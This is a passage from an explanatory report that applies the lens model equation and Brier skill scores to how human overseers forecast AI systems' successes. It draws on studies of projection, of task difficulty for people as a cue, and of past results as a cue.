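3. Drop the two middle terms. Ô is a weighted sum of cues, and u is uncorrelated with every cue, so Cov(Ô, u) = 0. For the same reason, Cov(e, F̂) = 0.
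4. Find the standard deviations of the parts. Since e is uncorrelated with Ô, the covariance of O with Ô is just the variance of Ô. Dividing it by the standard deviations of O (which is 1) and Ô gives their correlation, so R_e equals the standard deviation of Ô. The variances of Ô and e add up to 1, which leaves e with a standard deviation of √(1 − R_e²). In the same way, F̂ has a standard deviation of R_s and u has one of √(1 − R_s²).
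5. Write each remaining covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations. Cov(Ô, F̂) becomes G·R_e·R_s, and Cov(e, u) becomes C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

The derivation makes no assumption about how the overseer thinks or whether the outcomes depend linearly on the cues. The remainders contain whatever a weighted sum can't capture. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) leaves out the second term because it is usually small, but an analyst of free-text forecasts should keep it because it contains C, the main warning of missing cues.

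Step 3 requires both regressions to use the same cues. It fails if the analyst predicts the airline agent's success from database entries that the supervisor never sees, but predicts the supervisor's forecasts from the closing message alone. Stewart (1976), in *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation*, extended the equation to judgments that rest on different sets of cues, but using one list for both regressions is simpler.

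Small samples inflate R_e and R_s because a regression also fits chance patterns in the data. Ten cues unrelated to the outcomes would still give an R_e of about 0.34 over 88 cases. The remedy is to test the weights on cases not used to estimate them. In an insurance study that Doherty and colleagues describe, managers judged applicants on 66 cues, and the researchers held back 160 of their 360 case files for this test.

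### What a low value means

A low R_e means that the listed cues are poor predictors of what the AI system will do. Training the overseer won't help much, and she needs other information or more checking of finished work. Some of the shortfall may be random variation that nobody could predict. On the programming problems of Zhou and colleagues, the ceiling for the median system was about 0.86, so better cues could improve on an R_e of 0.61 but hardly on one of 0.84.

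A low G means the overseer weights the cues wrongly. She may rely on a cue that predicts little, neglect one that predicts a lot, or read one in the wrong direction. Working more carefully won't fix this, because applying the same weights more consistently doesn't correct them.

A low R_s is harder to interpret. The overseer may give different forecasts for cases with the same cues because she is tired or in a different mood. But she may also be following a consistent rule that the regression can't express, or using a cue that the regression leaves out.

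C is normally close to zero, and a low value doesn't need fixing. When C is clearly positive, the overseer is using valid information that the list or the weighted sum leaves out, which is one way people can outperform a statistical predictor. A negative C suggests that she responds to relevant information but interprets it in the wrong direction. For example, she might distrust every closing message that mentions an error, even though agents that mention errors have usually corrected them.

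### A worked example

Suppose an overseer predicts whether an AI system's answers to a range of tasks will be correct. An analyst has coded three cues, which are uncorrelated and standardized (rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Cue | Cue validity | Cue weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for a human | −0.10 | −0.60 | 0.0600 |
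| Length of the answer | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.0175 |
| Past success on this family of tasks | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.1800 |

With uncorrelated cues, each regression weight is simply the cue's correlation with the outcomes or the forecasts, so a calculator is enough:

R_e = √(0.10² + 0.05² + 0.60²) = 0.61

R_s = √(0.60² + 0.35² + 0.30²) = 0.76

G = (0.0600 + 0.0175 + 0.1800) ÷ (0.61 × 0.76) = 0.56

If C is 0, then r_a = 0.56 × 0.61 × 0.76 = 0.26.

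She reached an achievement of 0.26, while the cues allowed 0.61. With the right weights and her present consistency, she would have reached 0.46. With her present weights and perfect consistency, she would have reached only 0.34, which is also what a regression fitted to her forecasts would achieve. Her main problem is therefore the weights. Difficulty for a human accounts for 63 percent of the variance that the cues explain in her forecasts, but only 3 percent of the variance they explain in the outcomes. She apparently expects the system to do worse on tasks that a person would find hard. She also uses the system's record in the right direction, but gives it half the weight she gives difficulty.

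If residual agreement (C) were 0.20 with the same three cues, the second term of the equation would add 0.10 and raise her achievement to 0.36. More than a quarter of her achievement would then come from something the analyst had not listed.

The precision of these statistics also depends on the number of cases. If she made 88 forecasts, the average number in the studies Karelaia and Hogarth collected, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.26 runs from about 0.05 to 0.45. An analyst can resample the cases many times and recompute all the terms each time to check whether the weights remain the main problem in most of the samples.

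### Bias and the skill score

Because all these statistics are correlations, they ignore the level and the spread of the forecasts. The skill score takes account of both:

skill = 1 − (her Brier score ÷ the Brier score of always quoting the base rate)

The base rate is the share of cases in which the system succeeded. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than quoting the base rate every time, and a negative value is worse. The Brier score, being an average squared error, splits into parts:

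Brier score = (mean forecast − base rate)² + s_f² + s_o² − 2·r·s_f·s_o

Here r is achievement, and s_f and s_o are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes. Someone who always quotes the base rate has a Brier score of s_o². Dividing by s_o², subtracting the result from 1 and rearranging gives:

skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − ((mean forecast − base rate)/s_o)²

The formula comes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, and *Comparison of indicators to evaluate the performance of climate models* (2023) uses it to compare simulations with observed climate. The software library climpred, which checks climate forecasts, calls the second term the conditional bias and the third the unconditional bias. Forecasts have conditional bias when they spread out too much or too little for the information they contain, and unconditional bias when they are too high or too low on average.

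Suppose that the overseer in the example gives a mean forecast of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.20, while the system succeeds in 60 percent of cases. Then s_o is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, and:

skill = 0.066 − 0.023 − 0.167 = −0.12

Her Brier score is 0.27, and always answering "60 percent" would have scored 0.24. She can tell better cases from worse ones, if only weakly, and would still have done better to ignore them all. (The comparison is a little hard on her, since the analyst knows the base rate from outcomes that she had not seen.)

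If she lowered all her forecasts by 0.20, the third term would disappear and her skill would rise to 0.04. If she also reduced their spread to about 0.13, the second term would disappear too, leaving r², which is 0.07. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, therefore treat the squared correlation as a measure of potential rather than actual skill. Removing her optimism would prevent the worst errors but leave her forecasts hardly better than the base rate. If her matching were also perfect, her potential skill would be 0.21.

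*Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (1994) combines the lens model with the skill score. Two of its components are the biases, and a third is the match between forecaster and environment. The other four come from splitting predictability and consistency in two. Predictability can be low because events are hard to predict or because the display misreports the facts, and consistency can be low because the forecaster misreads the display or combines what she has read inconsistently. Separating the facts from the display suits the airline supervisor, who knows the booking only through the agent's message. The analyst then needs both the true value of a cue and the value that the message reported, which logs can often supply. Kirlik and Strauss, in *A Systems Perspective on Situation Awareness I*, also analyze judgments that people make through an interface, and Yates (1982), in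 *External Correspondence*, reviews other ways of splitting the Brier score.

### How other judges have done

The averages in Karelaia and Hogarth give a yardstick for these statistics. They cover judgments of many kinds, from hail forecasts to graduate admissions.

| Judgments | r_a | G | R_e | R_s | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All environments | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Two cues | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
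| Three cues | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| More than three cues | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Field studies | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Experts | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| No practice during the study | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Invented overseer | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

By this standard, the hypothetical overseer's consistency is ordinary and her matching is poor. Matching is lower when there are more than three cues, while predictability and consistency do not change. An overseer of an AI system usually has more than three cues, so 0.71 is a fairer benchmark for her matching than 0.81.

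The overall averages are probably also too high because most of the environments come from learning experiments, and Karelaia and Hogarth counted only the last block of trials, after people had practiced. Where people had no practice, the average achievement was 0.44. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, which covers 1,032 people and 43 judgment tasks, found a similar average of 0.42, with a range from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professions. An overseer with an achievement of 0.45 would do about as well as people usually do.

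The average C deserves less confidence than the other figures. Many experimental papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for those, which was reasonable for artificial tasks but lowers the average. The high C they found for experts suggests that experienced people use information that researchers fail to list. Experts also had the lowest matching, but this difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for C and task predictability.

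Among environments with more than three cues, achievement averaged 0.62 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves, as readers of an agent's report do, and 0.46 when the researcher supplied the cue values. Matching was higher (0.80 against 0.67), but consistency was lower (0.75 against 0.83). Only 27 environments were of the first, more realistic kind, so these averages are still a rough benchmark for free-text forecasts.

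All these averages come from the 2007 working paper, which covers 259 environments from 78 papers. Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 article covers 249 environments from 86 papers, so its averages may differ slightly. Anyone who quotes a figure should say which version it comes from.

### What goes wrong and how to notice

Cues are rarely as independent as in the worked example. Suppose that only the system's past success bears on the outcome, and that human difficulty correlates with past success at −0.50. Difficulty then has a cue validity of −0.30 because of that correlation, but its regression weight is zero. An overseer who predicts from difficulty alone gets a G of 0.50. If the two cues correlated at −0.90, her G would be 0.90. A high G therefore shows that her predictions resemble the best ones, but it is little evidence of which cues she used.

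Analysts can detect correlated cues by checking whether a cue's regression weight differs sharply from its plain correlation, or whether the weights change a lot from one random half of the cases to the other. They should report each cue's weight and correlation, and merge cues that are nearly duplicates. The psychologist John Castellan criticized G on mathematical grounds in 1973 and again in 1992. Karelaia and Hogarth found little evidence of the problem in their averages, but suggest that this may be because most of their studies had two or three cues, often uncorrelated. They also point out that people may switch between interchangeable cues from case to case, which a single set of weights can't represent.

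Omitting a cue that the overseer uses lowers R_s and may make her look inconsistent when she isn't. Doherty and colleagues treat 1 − R_s² as a measure of inconsistency, which is right only if the list of cues is complete and a weighted sum describes her rule. One way to check is to have her forecast the same cases twice. If her slips are independent, the correlation between the two sets of forecasts is the highest R_s² that any list of cues could give. Suppose this correlation is 0.81, which would allow an R_s of 0.90, but her actual R_s is 0.60. Most of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained then comes from something steady in her forecasts. If this also predicts the outcomes, C will usually move away from zero.

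Curved relations produce the same symptoms. An AI system may do badly on its shortest answers, which skip steps, and on its longest, which lose track of the task. The correlation between length and success can then be close to zero even though length is informative. If the overseer knows the pattern and trusts medium-length answers, her good judgment contributes to C and not to G. Cues can also modify one another. For example, a confident tone may be a good sign on routine tasks and a bad one on unusual tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues caution that when cues combine non-additively, it may be difficult or impossible to determine how important each one is.

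The analyst can plot the residuals against each cue to look for curves, and then add the squares and products of the listed cues to both regressions. If C falls toward zero, it came from curved relations or interactions between cues that the original regressions left out. If C doesn't change, a cue is probably missing. Each added term is another coefficient to estimate, so this works better with 300 cases than with 80.

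When outcomes are yes-or-no, a straight-line regression can predict impossible success probabilities, such as 1.1 or −0.2, and the correlation between forecasts and outcomes depends on the base rate. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, that correlation can reach at most 0.80 when the system succeeds half the time, and 0.58 when it succeeds nine times in ten. An overseer's achievement may therefore drop when the system improves, even if she distinguishes successes from failures as well as before. This means achievement is not directly comparable across systems with very different success rates.

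Logistic regression, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, is the usual alternative to linear regression. Because its predictions are a curved function of the cues, the middle terms in step 3 may not be zero, and the equation holds only approximately. An analyst who uses it should check how far the sum of the terms is from the directly computed r_a. *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria* compares several solutions on the same patient data, including logistic regression and linear regression on judgments adjusted by the judge's confidence. The confidence adjustment is unnecessary when overseers already give probabilities. Running both kinds of regression takes little effort, and a diagnosis that changes with the method is too unreliable to act on.

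Averaging people's judgments is a good way to improve forecasts, but it hides how inconsistent each person is. In the insurance study, the consistency of the 16 managers ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 on fresh cases. When the researchers averaged the managers' judgments before running the regression, the composite scored 0.74, higher than any manager, because individual slips cancel out in an average. The analyst should therefore compute the statistics for each overseer and only then average them. Even then, the averaged statistics may not satisfy the lens model equation. Putting Karelaia and Hogarth's overall means into it gives 0.53 rather than their mean achievement of 0.55.

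### Captured and reported weights

The regression on the forecasts yields captured weights, which describe how the overseer appears to use the cues. Her own account may differ. To compare the two, the analyst can ask her, after the last case, to divide 100 points among the cues and to say whether each one raises or lowers her forecast. Asking earlier might change how she judges.

On the same scale, the captured weights of the overseer in the worked example are 48 for difficulty, 28 for length and 24 for past success. Suppose that she reports 20, 20 and 60, with the correct directions. The analyst can apply both sets to the standardized cues and see which better predicts her forecasts on fresh cases. The captured weights would correlate with her forecasts at about 0.76 and the reported weights at 0.56. But the reported weights would correlate with the outcomes at 0.59, more than twice her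 actual achievement. This overseer knows that past success matters most but does not act on it, so telling her that it matters would only repeat what she already believes.

Doherty and colleagues describe a study of faculty salaries at Bowling Green State University in which volunteers assigned salaries to profiles of colleagues, and 40 of them also stated how much weight they gave each fact. For all 40, the captured weights predicted fresh judgments better than the stated weights did. Doherty and colleagues also describe a reenactment of the negotiations over a bitter 1971 strike at Dow Chemical, with three of the original negotiators from each side. The negotiators' stated weights did not closely match their ratings of possible contracts, and they wrongly felt confident that they understood their counterparts' priorities.

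People are better at recognizing their weights than at stating them. Forty accounting students each judged 160 invented job offers with 19 attributes. Eleven of them returned for a second session and looked through the weights estimated from all 40 students' judgments. Seven picked out their own, when each had a 1 in 40 chance of doing so by guessing. Doherty and colleagues compare this to recognizing one's own face in photographs without being able to describe it. The group was small and had volunteered to return, but Doherty and colleagues report that later studies replicated the result. An analyst could run a similar test by asking each overseer to pick out her own weights from several sets.

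A mismatch can occur even when the overseer has insight. She may judge too inconsistently for any description to fit, or the analyst may have measured something other than what she meant. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found signs of the second problem in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, which compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from AI systems with how they rated 29,347 responses. People who especially valued a quality, such as factual accuracy, did not give higher ratings to responses that scored well on a text measure of it, but they did favor responses from the AI systems that other participants perceived as strong on it. Concrete requests were more informative, since people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

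These participants rated responses they liked or disliked and made no predictions, so the result may not carry over to forecasts. It still seems wise to ask overseers about a cue in the terms the analyst used to code it, such as "number of words" rather than "thoroughness". Chen and colleagues also had a median of only six conversations per person, so their estimates of individual weights were poor. Before comparing an overseer's report with her captured weights, the analyst should estimate those weights separately from each half of her cases. If the two sets of weights differ, her report is unlikely to match either.

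## Task difficulty and the overseer's own choices as cues

The overseer in the worked example relied mainly on how hard a task would be for a person, although this hardly predicted what the AI system got right. Her numbers were invented, but real overseers also rely on this cue. Doing so is a form of projection, which means predicting an AI system from what is true of people in general or of oneself. An overseer who projects may expect the system to fail where people fail, or to choose what she would choose. Human difficulty and the overseer's own choices are always available as cues, even before the system has done anything.

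### How much people weight human difficulty

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) is the most thorough study of the first cue. It uses 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux measured each question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong, with an average of about 42 adults answering each question. They then gave each question once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for the adults, and it failed about one question in five at every level of difficulty. A question's difficulty for humans explained 0.2 percent of the variance in ChatGPT's success, which corresponds to a cue validity of about −0.04.

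For the judgment side of the lens model, 911 people each tried to answer ten of the questions and forecast ChatGPT's result on each one. Another 222 forecast the results of a randomly chosen person. Both groups earned money for accuracy. When a question was 10 percentage points harder for people, forecasts fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and by about 6.5 points for a person. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90 percent chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and about a 65 percent chance on the hardest, overestimating it on easy questions and underestimating it on hard ones.

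Difficulty explained about 12 percent of the variance in the forecasts for ChatGPT, so its cue weight was about −0.35 across all participants. Some participants were more optimistic than others about every question, which weakens the correlation. With those differences removed, the published regressions imply a typical weight of about −0.4 within one person. Participants therefore gave considerable weight to difficulty, even though it had almost no validity as a cue.

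The gentler slope for ChatGPT does not necessarily mean that people partly understood this, because it may just reflect a belief that ChatGPT is good at mathematics. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people had a slope of −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT.

Difficulty also influenced what people inferred from a single result. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people place everyone they judge on one scale of ability. Nearly everyone with some ability solves an easy question, so failing one is strong evidence of low ability, while solving a hard question is strong evidence of high ability. To test whether people reason this way about ChatGPT, Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants for a forecast on one hard question, showed them ChatGPT's result on a different question, and asked for the forecast again. They estimated that a success on a hard question raised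 the forecast about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on an easy question lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. This reasoning works for people, but ChatGPT's failures were spread evenly over the range of difficulty, so its failure on an easy question was no more informative than its failure on a hard one.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same penalty for easy failures but mostly did not. They had 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 when the errors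 were on simple diagrams and $0.25 when they were on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). However, errors on simple diagrams lowered how useful participants found AI in general slightly more than errors on complex ones did.

The sample was large enough to detect a difference of about $0.05, so a smaller penalty may exist. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the two patterns of error were equally easy to notice. Their participants had also seen ten results, while those who revised their forecasts for ChatGPT had seen one. People may rely most on how hard a task is for humans when they have little other evidence.

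### Effects on delegation

Projection can also lead people to hand over the wrong tasks to AI systems. Someone who ranks people and AI systems on a single scale of ability can't easily believe that a system is better than people at hard tasks and worse at easy ones. If she sees it beat people at either, she will conclude that it is more able than people and use it for both.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with a set of easy questions, which people solved 78 percent of the time, and a set of hard ones, which they solved 23 percent of the time. The AI solved 66 percent of each set, so the best plan was to use it only for the hard questions. Participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, saw the result of each choice, and then decided who should handle ten more questions of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo, and displayed its answers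 as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, the instructions described it impersonally as a "black box".

When the AI was presented as the human-like Morgan, 34 percent of participants used it for everything, compared with 15 percent when it was presented as a black box. With Morgan, 55 percent chose the best plan, compared with 73 percent with the black box. The second result is less secure, because in an earlier sample of 309 people the black box reduced full adoption but did not lead more people to the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which set was hard for people, so they labeled the sets "grade school" and "high school" the second time. The stakes were also modest, since using the AI for everything yields about 13.2 correct answers out of 20 and the best plan yields 14.4.

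Dreyfuss and Raux's field study looked at errors that a person would be unlikely to make. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, matches each question to a stock of vetted answers, so when it errs, it gives a sound answer to the wrong question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy may get advice on where to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but the first is an understandable mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real exchanges like this, in which parents rated the two answers as equally useless but one misunderstanding as more reasonable. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones, which reflected either two reasonable misunderstandings or two odd ones.

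Estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80 percent more after odd errors than after reasonable ones. Offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39 percent of participants chose the chatbot after odd errors and 49 percent after reasonable ones. Within three weeks, 1.3 and 3.3 percent, respectively, had used it, only about 21 people in total. The experiment measures the weight of this cue but not its validity, because a study of one chatbot can't show whether chatbots that make odder errors also make more errors. Most of this chatbot's answers were useful, so the parents it put off were probably too pessimistic.

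### Whether human difficulty predicts the errors of current systems

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and a current system would probably answer nearly all of the 414 questions correctly. That would leave hardly any failures for human difficulty, or any other cue, to predict. On harder tasks, human difficulty is sometimes a valid cue.

The best recent evidence on individual cases comes from *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026), a set of 200 Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to different senses of one word. The answer *advocaat*, for example, is a lawyer, a drink similar to eggnog and the surname of a football coach. Three people attempted every puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8 percent overall and 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that all three people missed. This implies that it solved about 93 percent of the others and failed about four times as often on the 43. The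 yes-or-no cue "all three people missed it" has a validity of about −0.27.

An overseer is therefore right to be less confident about such puzzles. But one who expects the system to fail on them because three people did will be wrong nearly three times out of four. The cue is useful for ranking the puzzles but is a poor guide to the system's actual chance of success.

Two other studies also find that people and AI systems share some difficulties:

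- *HUME* (2025) compared people and AI systems on 19 combinations of text task and language. The rank correlation between human and AI performance averaged 0.52, and was 0.47 for GPT-5. These are correlations between whole tasks, so they don't show whether difficulty predicts failures on single cases within a task.
- *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that sentence structures that confuse people also confuse AI systems. How closely the two matched depended on the structure. AI accuracy was closest to human accuracy on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation.

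In other settings, human difficulty is a poor cue to AI performance. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short answers, found that agreement among human graders did not reliably predict how well an AI system agreed with them. People disagree when the grading rules are vague, while AI systems often have trouble with things like children's spelling. Disagreement between graders is only one kind of human difficulty, so this result may not extend to tasks that people get wrong.

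Some cues have validity for AI systems and almost none for people. On Japanese quiz questions, *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) reports that AI accuracy dropped sharply when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while human accuracy hardly changed. The human results come from a buzzer quiz, so the two accuracy levels are not directly comparable. An overseer who predicts AI accuracy from what she would find hard has no reason to check whether the answer has a Wikipedia entry.

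A task's difficulty for people seems to be most useful as a cue where people and the AI system fail for the same reason, such as an obscure word or a tangled sentence. This reading is tentative because the studies differ in tasks, systems and measures of difficulty. It is unclear whether the cue's validity has changed as AI systems have improved. On the tasks in *HUME*, the correlation with human performance was about the same for GPT-4.1 (0.43) as for the newer GPT-5 (0.47). The validities of −0.04 in school mathematics and −0.27 in Dutch puzzles come from different questions as well as different systems, so the difference may reflect the tasks rather than progress in AI.

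An analyst using this cue has to measure it on people. Asking an AI system to rate the difficulty of each case is cheaper but risky. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger AI systems were not reliably better at matching students' actual difficulties, and tended to agree with one another on wrong estimates. Average human performance may also differ from what a particular overseer finds hard. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) found, in a small illustration with ten images, that people's confidence varied widely on the same image, and that images with equal human accuracy could differ in average confidence. It is therefore worth recording both the average failure rate, whose validity applies to every overseer, and the overseer's own rating, which may better explain her forecasts.

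### The overseer's own choices

Overseers can't use difficulty as a cue when a task has no correct answer. For example, when an AI system decides how much of its user's money to risk, the overseer has to predict a preference. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) studied such predictions with 300 people in the United States. Participants first made their own choices in nine problems with real money at stake, measured in tokens. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot acting for a human user in the same nine problems and one new one. They saw the exact instructions the chatbot had received and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 percent of the actual average. The chatbot was GPT-4o, though participants didn't know this, and it had to choose without reasoning first.

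| Problem | People's own choice | Prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice | Relative accuracy | Slope on own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager from 100 tokens, 35% chance to triple it | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Wager from 200 tokens, 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens in 60 days that equal 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
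| Gift from 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, recipient gets half | 28 | 30 | 39 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess (0–100) | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Relative accuracy measures how close the average prediction is to the AI's choice compared with the average human choice. It is 0 if the prediction equals the average human choice, 1 if it equals the AI's choice, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both. For the gift out of 100 tokens, the prediction was 4.4 tokens from the human average and 17.3 from GPT-4o's choice, so relative accuracy was 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 17.3) = 0.20, and no other problem scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if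 both cooperate than if both defect. People expected the AI to cooperate about half the time, but it cooperated one time in ten.

The measure gives a slightly high score in one case because it ignores direction. In the first problem, people predicted that the AI would wager a little more than they did, but it wagered far less. Their prediction was further from the AI's actual wager than their own average wager was, yet it still scores 0.15.

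The slopes in the last column show a second kind of projection. When one participant gave away 10 more tokens than another, their prediction of the AI's gift was on average 3.5 tokens higher. He and colleagues used the new problem, a gift from 200 tokens that participants had not faced themselves, to test whether people were just repeating their own remembered answers. People who had been generous in the other gift problems still predicted a more generous AI, while their choices in the wagering problems explained very little of these predictions. People therefore seem to attribute their own generosity to the AI, not just their particular answers.

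In September 2025, another 300 people made the same choices and predicted the average choices of other participants instead of the AI's. The slopes were similar, from 0.22 to 0.59, so people projected their own choices onto the AI about as much as onto one another. However, the average predictions about people were much more accurate than those about the AI.

### From differences between people to a lens model analysis

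The slopes can't serve as cue weights because they compare different people on one problem, while a lens model analysis compares different cases within one person. GPT-4o's choice in a problem is the same no matter who predicts it, so differences between people's own choices can't help predict it. But one person's own choice changes from problem to problem, and it can be a valid cue if the AI tends to give or risk more in the same problems as that person does.

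The published averages allow a rough version of this analysis if the 300 participants' average choices and predictions are treated as one overseer's, with every problem on the 0-to-100 scale that He and colleagues use to pool their data. Across the nine problems, this overseer's own choices correlate at 0.98 with her predictions (the cue's weight) and at −0.59 with GPT-4o's choices (its validity). Her achievement, the correlation between her predictions and GPT-4o's choices, is −0.51, so her predictions tend to be higher on problems where GPT-4o's choices are lower. A real overseer's weight would be lower, since averaging removes each person's quirks. Nine problems, four of them variations on the same gift, are also far too few for a firm estimate of validity.

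The validity may change sign between systems from the same company. He and colleagues also ran the problems on GPT-4o mini, which cooperated 93 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Its choices correlate with people's at 0.53 over the nine problems, and at 0.25 without the prisoner's dilemma. Participants were predicting an unnamed chatbot, so some of their error came from not knowing which system it was.

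He and colleagues show in a theoretical model that this error can make a better AI system harmful. Suppose a user who decides by habit misses her ideal choice by 10 tokens, and looking into the problem properly would take too much effort. An AI system would miss by 22 tokens, but because she projects, she perceives a miss of only 11, half the true size. She rightly sticks to her habit. If an improved system misses by 18, she perceives 9 and hands over the decision, and her loss grows from 10 tokens to 18. A user who perceived the full miss would not hand over the decision.

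### Is projection a reasonable default?

Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. A typical user knows little about how a system works or what its training covered, so she may do well to start from what she knows about people. Their model makes this precise. The weight she should put on human difficulty is

λ = variance of the noise in her information about the AI ÷ (that variance + variance of AI difficulty around human difficulty)

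If her information is very noisy, λ is close to 1 and she should rely almost entirely on human difficulty. As she learns more about the system, λ should fall toward 0. Ignoring human difficulty and learning about each task separately would avoid the bias but might take much longer. She can defend using her own choices as a cue in the same way. Someone who has no idea how a chatbot trained on human writing will divide money can treat herself as a sample of one.

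This is a good argument for a first forecast if the cue has some validity. It holds on the Dutch puzzles, where those that were harder for humans tended to be harder for the AI too. It fails on the school mathematics questions, but participants could hardly have known that in advance. If the argument is right, people should also project less as they gain experience, but there is little sign of this. He and colleagues found that people who used AI at least two days a week were no more accurate than others, and neither were paying subscribers or people who had used GPT systems before. Typical errors were a little over 30 points on the 100-point scale, and heavy use changed them by about 0.1 points. Heavy users did not project their own choices significantly less either.

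This evidence compares people at one moment, and everyday chatbot use teaches people little about prisoner's dilemmas. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues more generally that misperceptions can outlast repeated use, because a system's capability is hard to learn. The 60 practice choices with Morgan are a stronger test of whether experience helps, since participants saw the result of each choice. A third of participants still ended up using the AI for everything, but more than half found the best plan. Relevant feedback may therefore help even when general familiarity with AI does not.

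Looking at the system's behavior may also help overseers predict it. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 11 percent of participants copied text from the page at least once, perhaps to put the question to a chatbot. These participants' errors were about 15 percent smaller than those of the other participants.

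## Past successes and failures as cues

An overseer who has watched an AI system work can also use its record as a cue. Suppose the airline supervisor has seen the agent change three seat reservations correctly and must now predict whether it will handle a refund correctly. Her inference from the record may be wrong because the three successes were luck, or because the agent is good at seat changes but bad at refunds.

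### What people infer from a single answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a record of only one answer. Each respondent read a question and estimated how likely an unnamed AI system was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the system had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions, drawn from 16,347 questions in 79 benchmark tasks, which ranged from law and chemistry to puzzles about soccer players swapping positions.

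In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most answers did not change people's forecasts. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, gives people no reason to revise a forecast about arithmetic. To collect enough revisions, the researchers trained a text classifier on the early responses, used it to pick pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and repeated this over seven rounds. As a result, revisions are more common in the data than they would be in daily use. The final data set has 18,972 judgments, 492 of which are majority verdicts from at least eight people.

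Respondents revised their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Over 10,000 random pairs, the classifier estimated the average chance of a revision at 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier was trained on pairs chosen to produce revisions. The difference need not be a bias, since someone who expects a system to succeed is more surprised by a failure and should react to it more. Some respondents also reasoned about difficulty, as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did. One explained a revision by writing that the system "had a problem with an easy question".

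### The classifier as a captured policy

The researchers tested how well several methods could predict which pairs of questions would change people's forecasts. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen pair that changed forecasts higher than a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised it to 0.69. The best method, a small language model called BERT that the researchers had fine-tuned on the judgments, used the text of both questions and reached 0.81. GPT-4, given only ten examples, scored 0.64.

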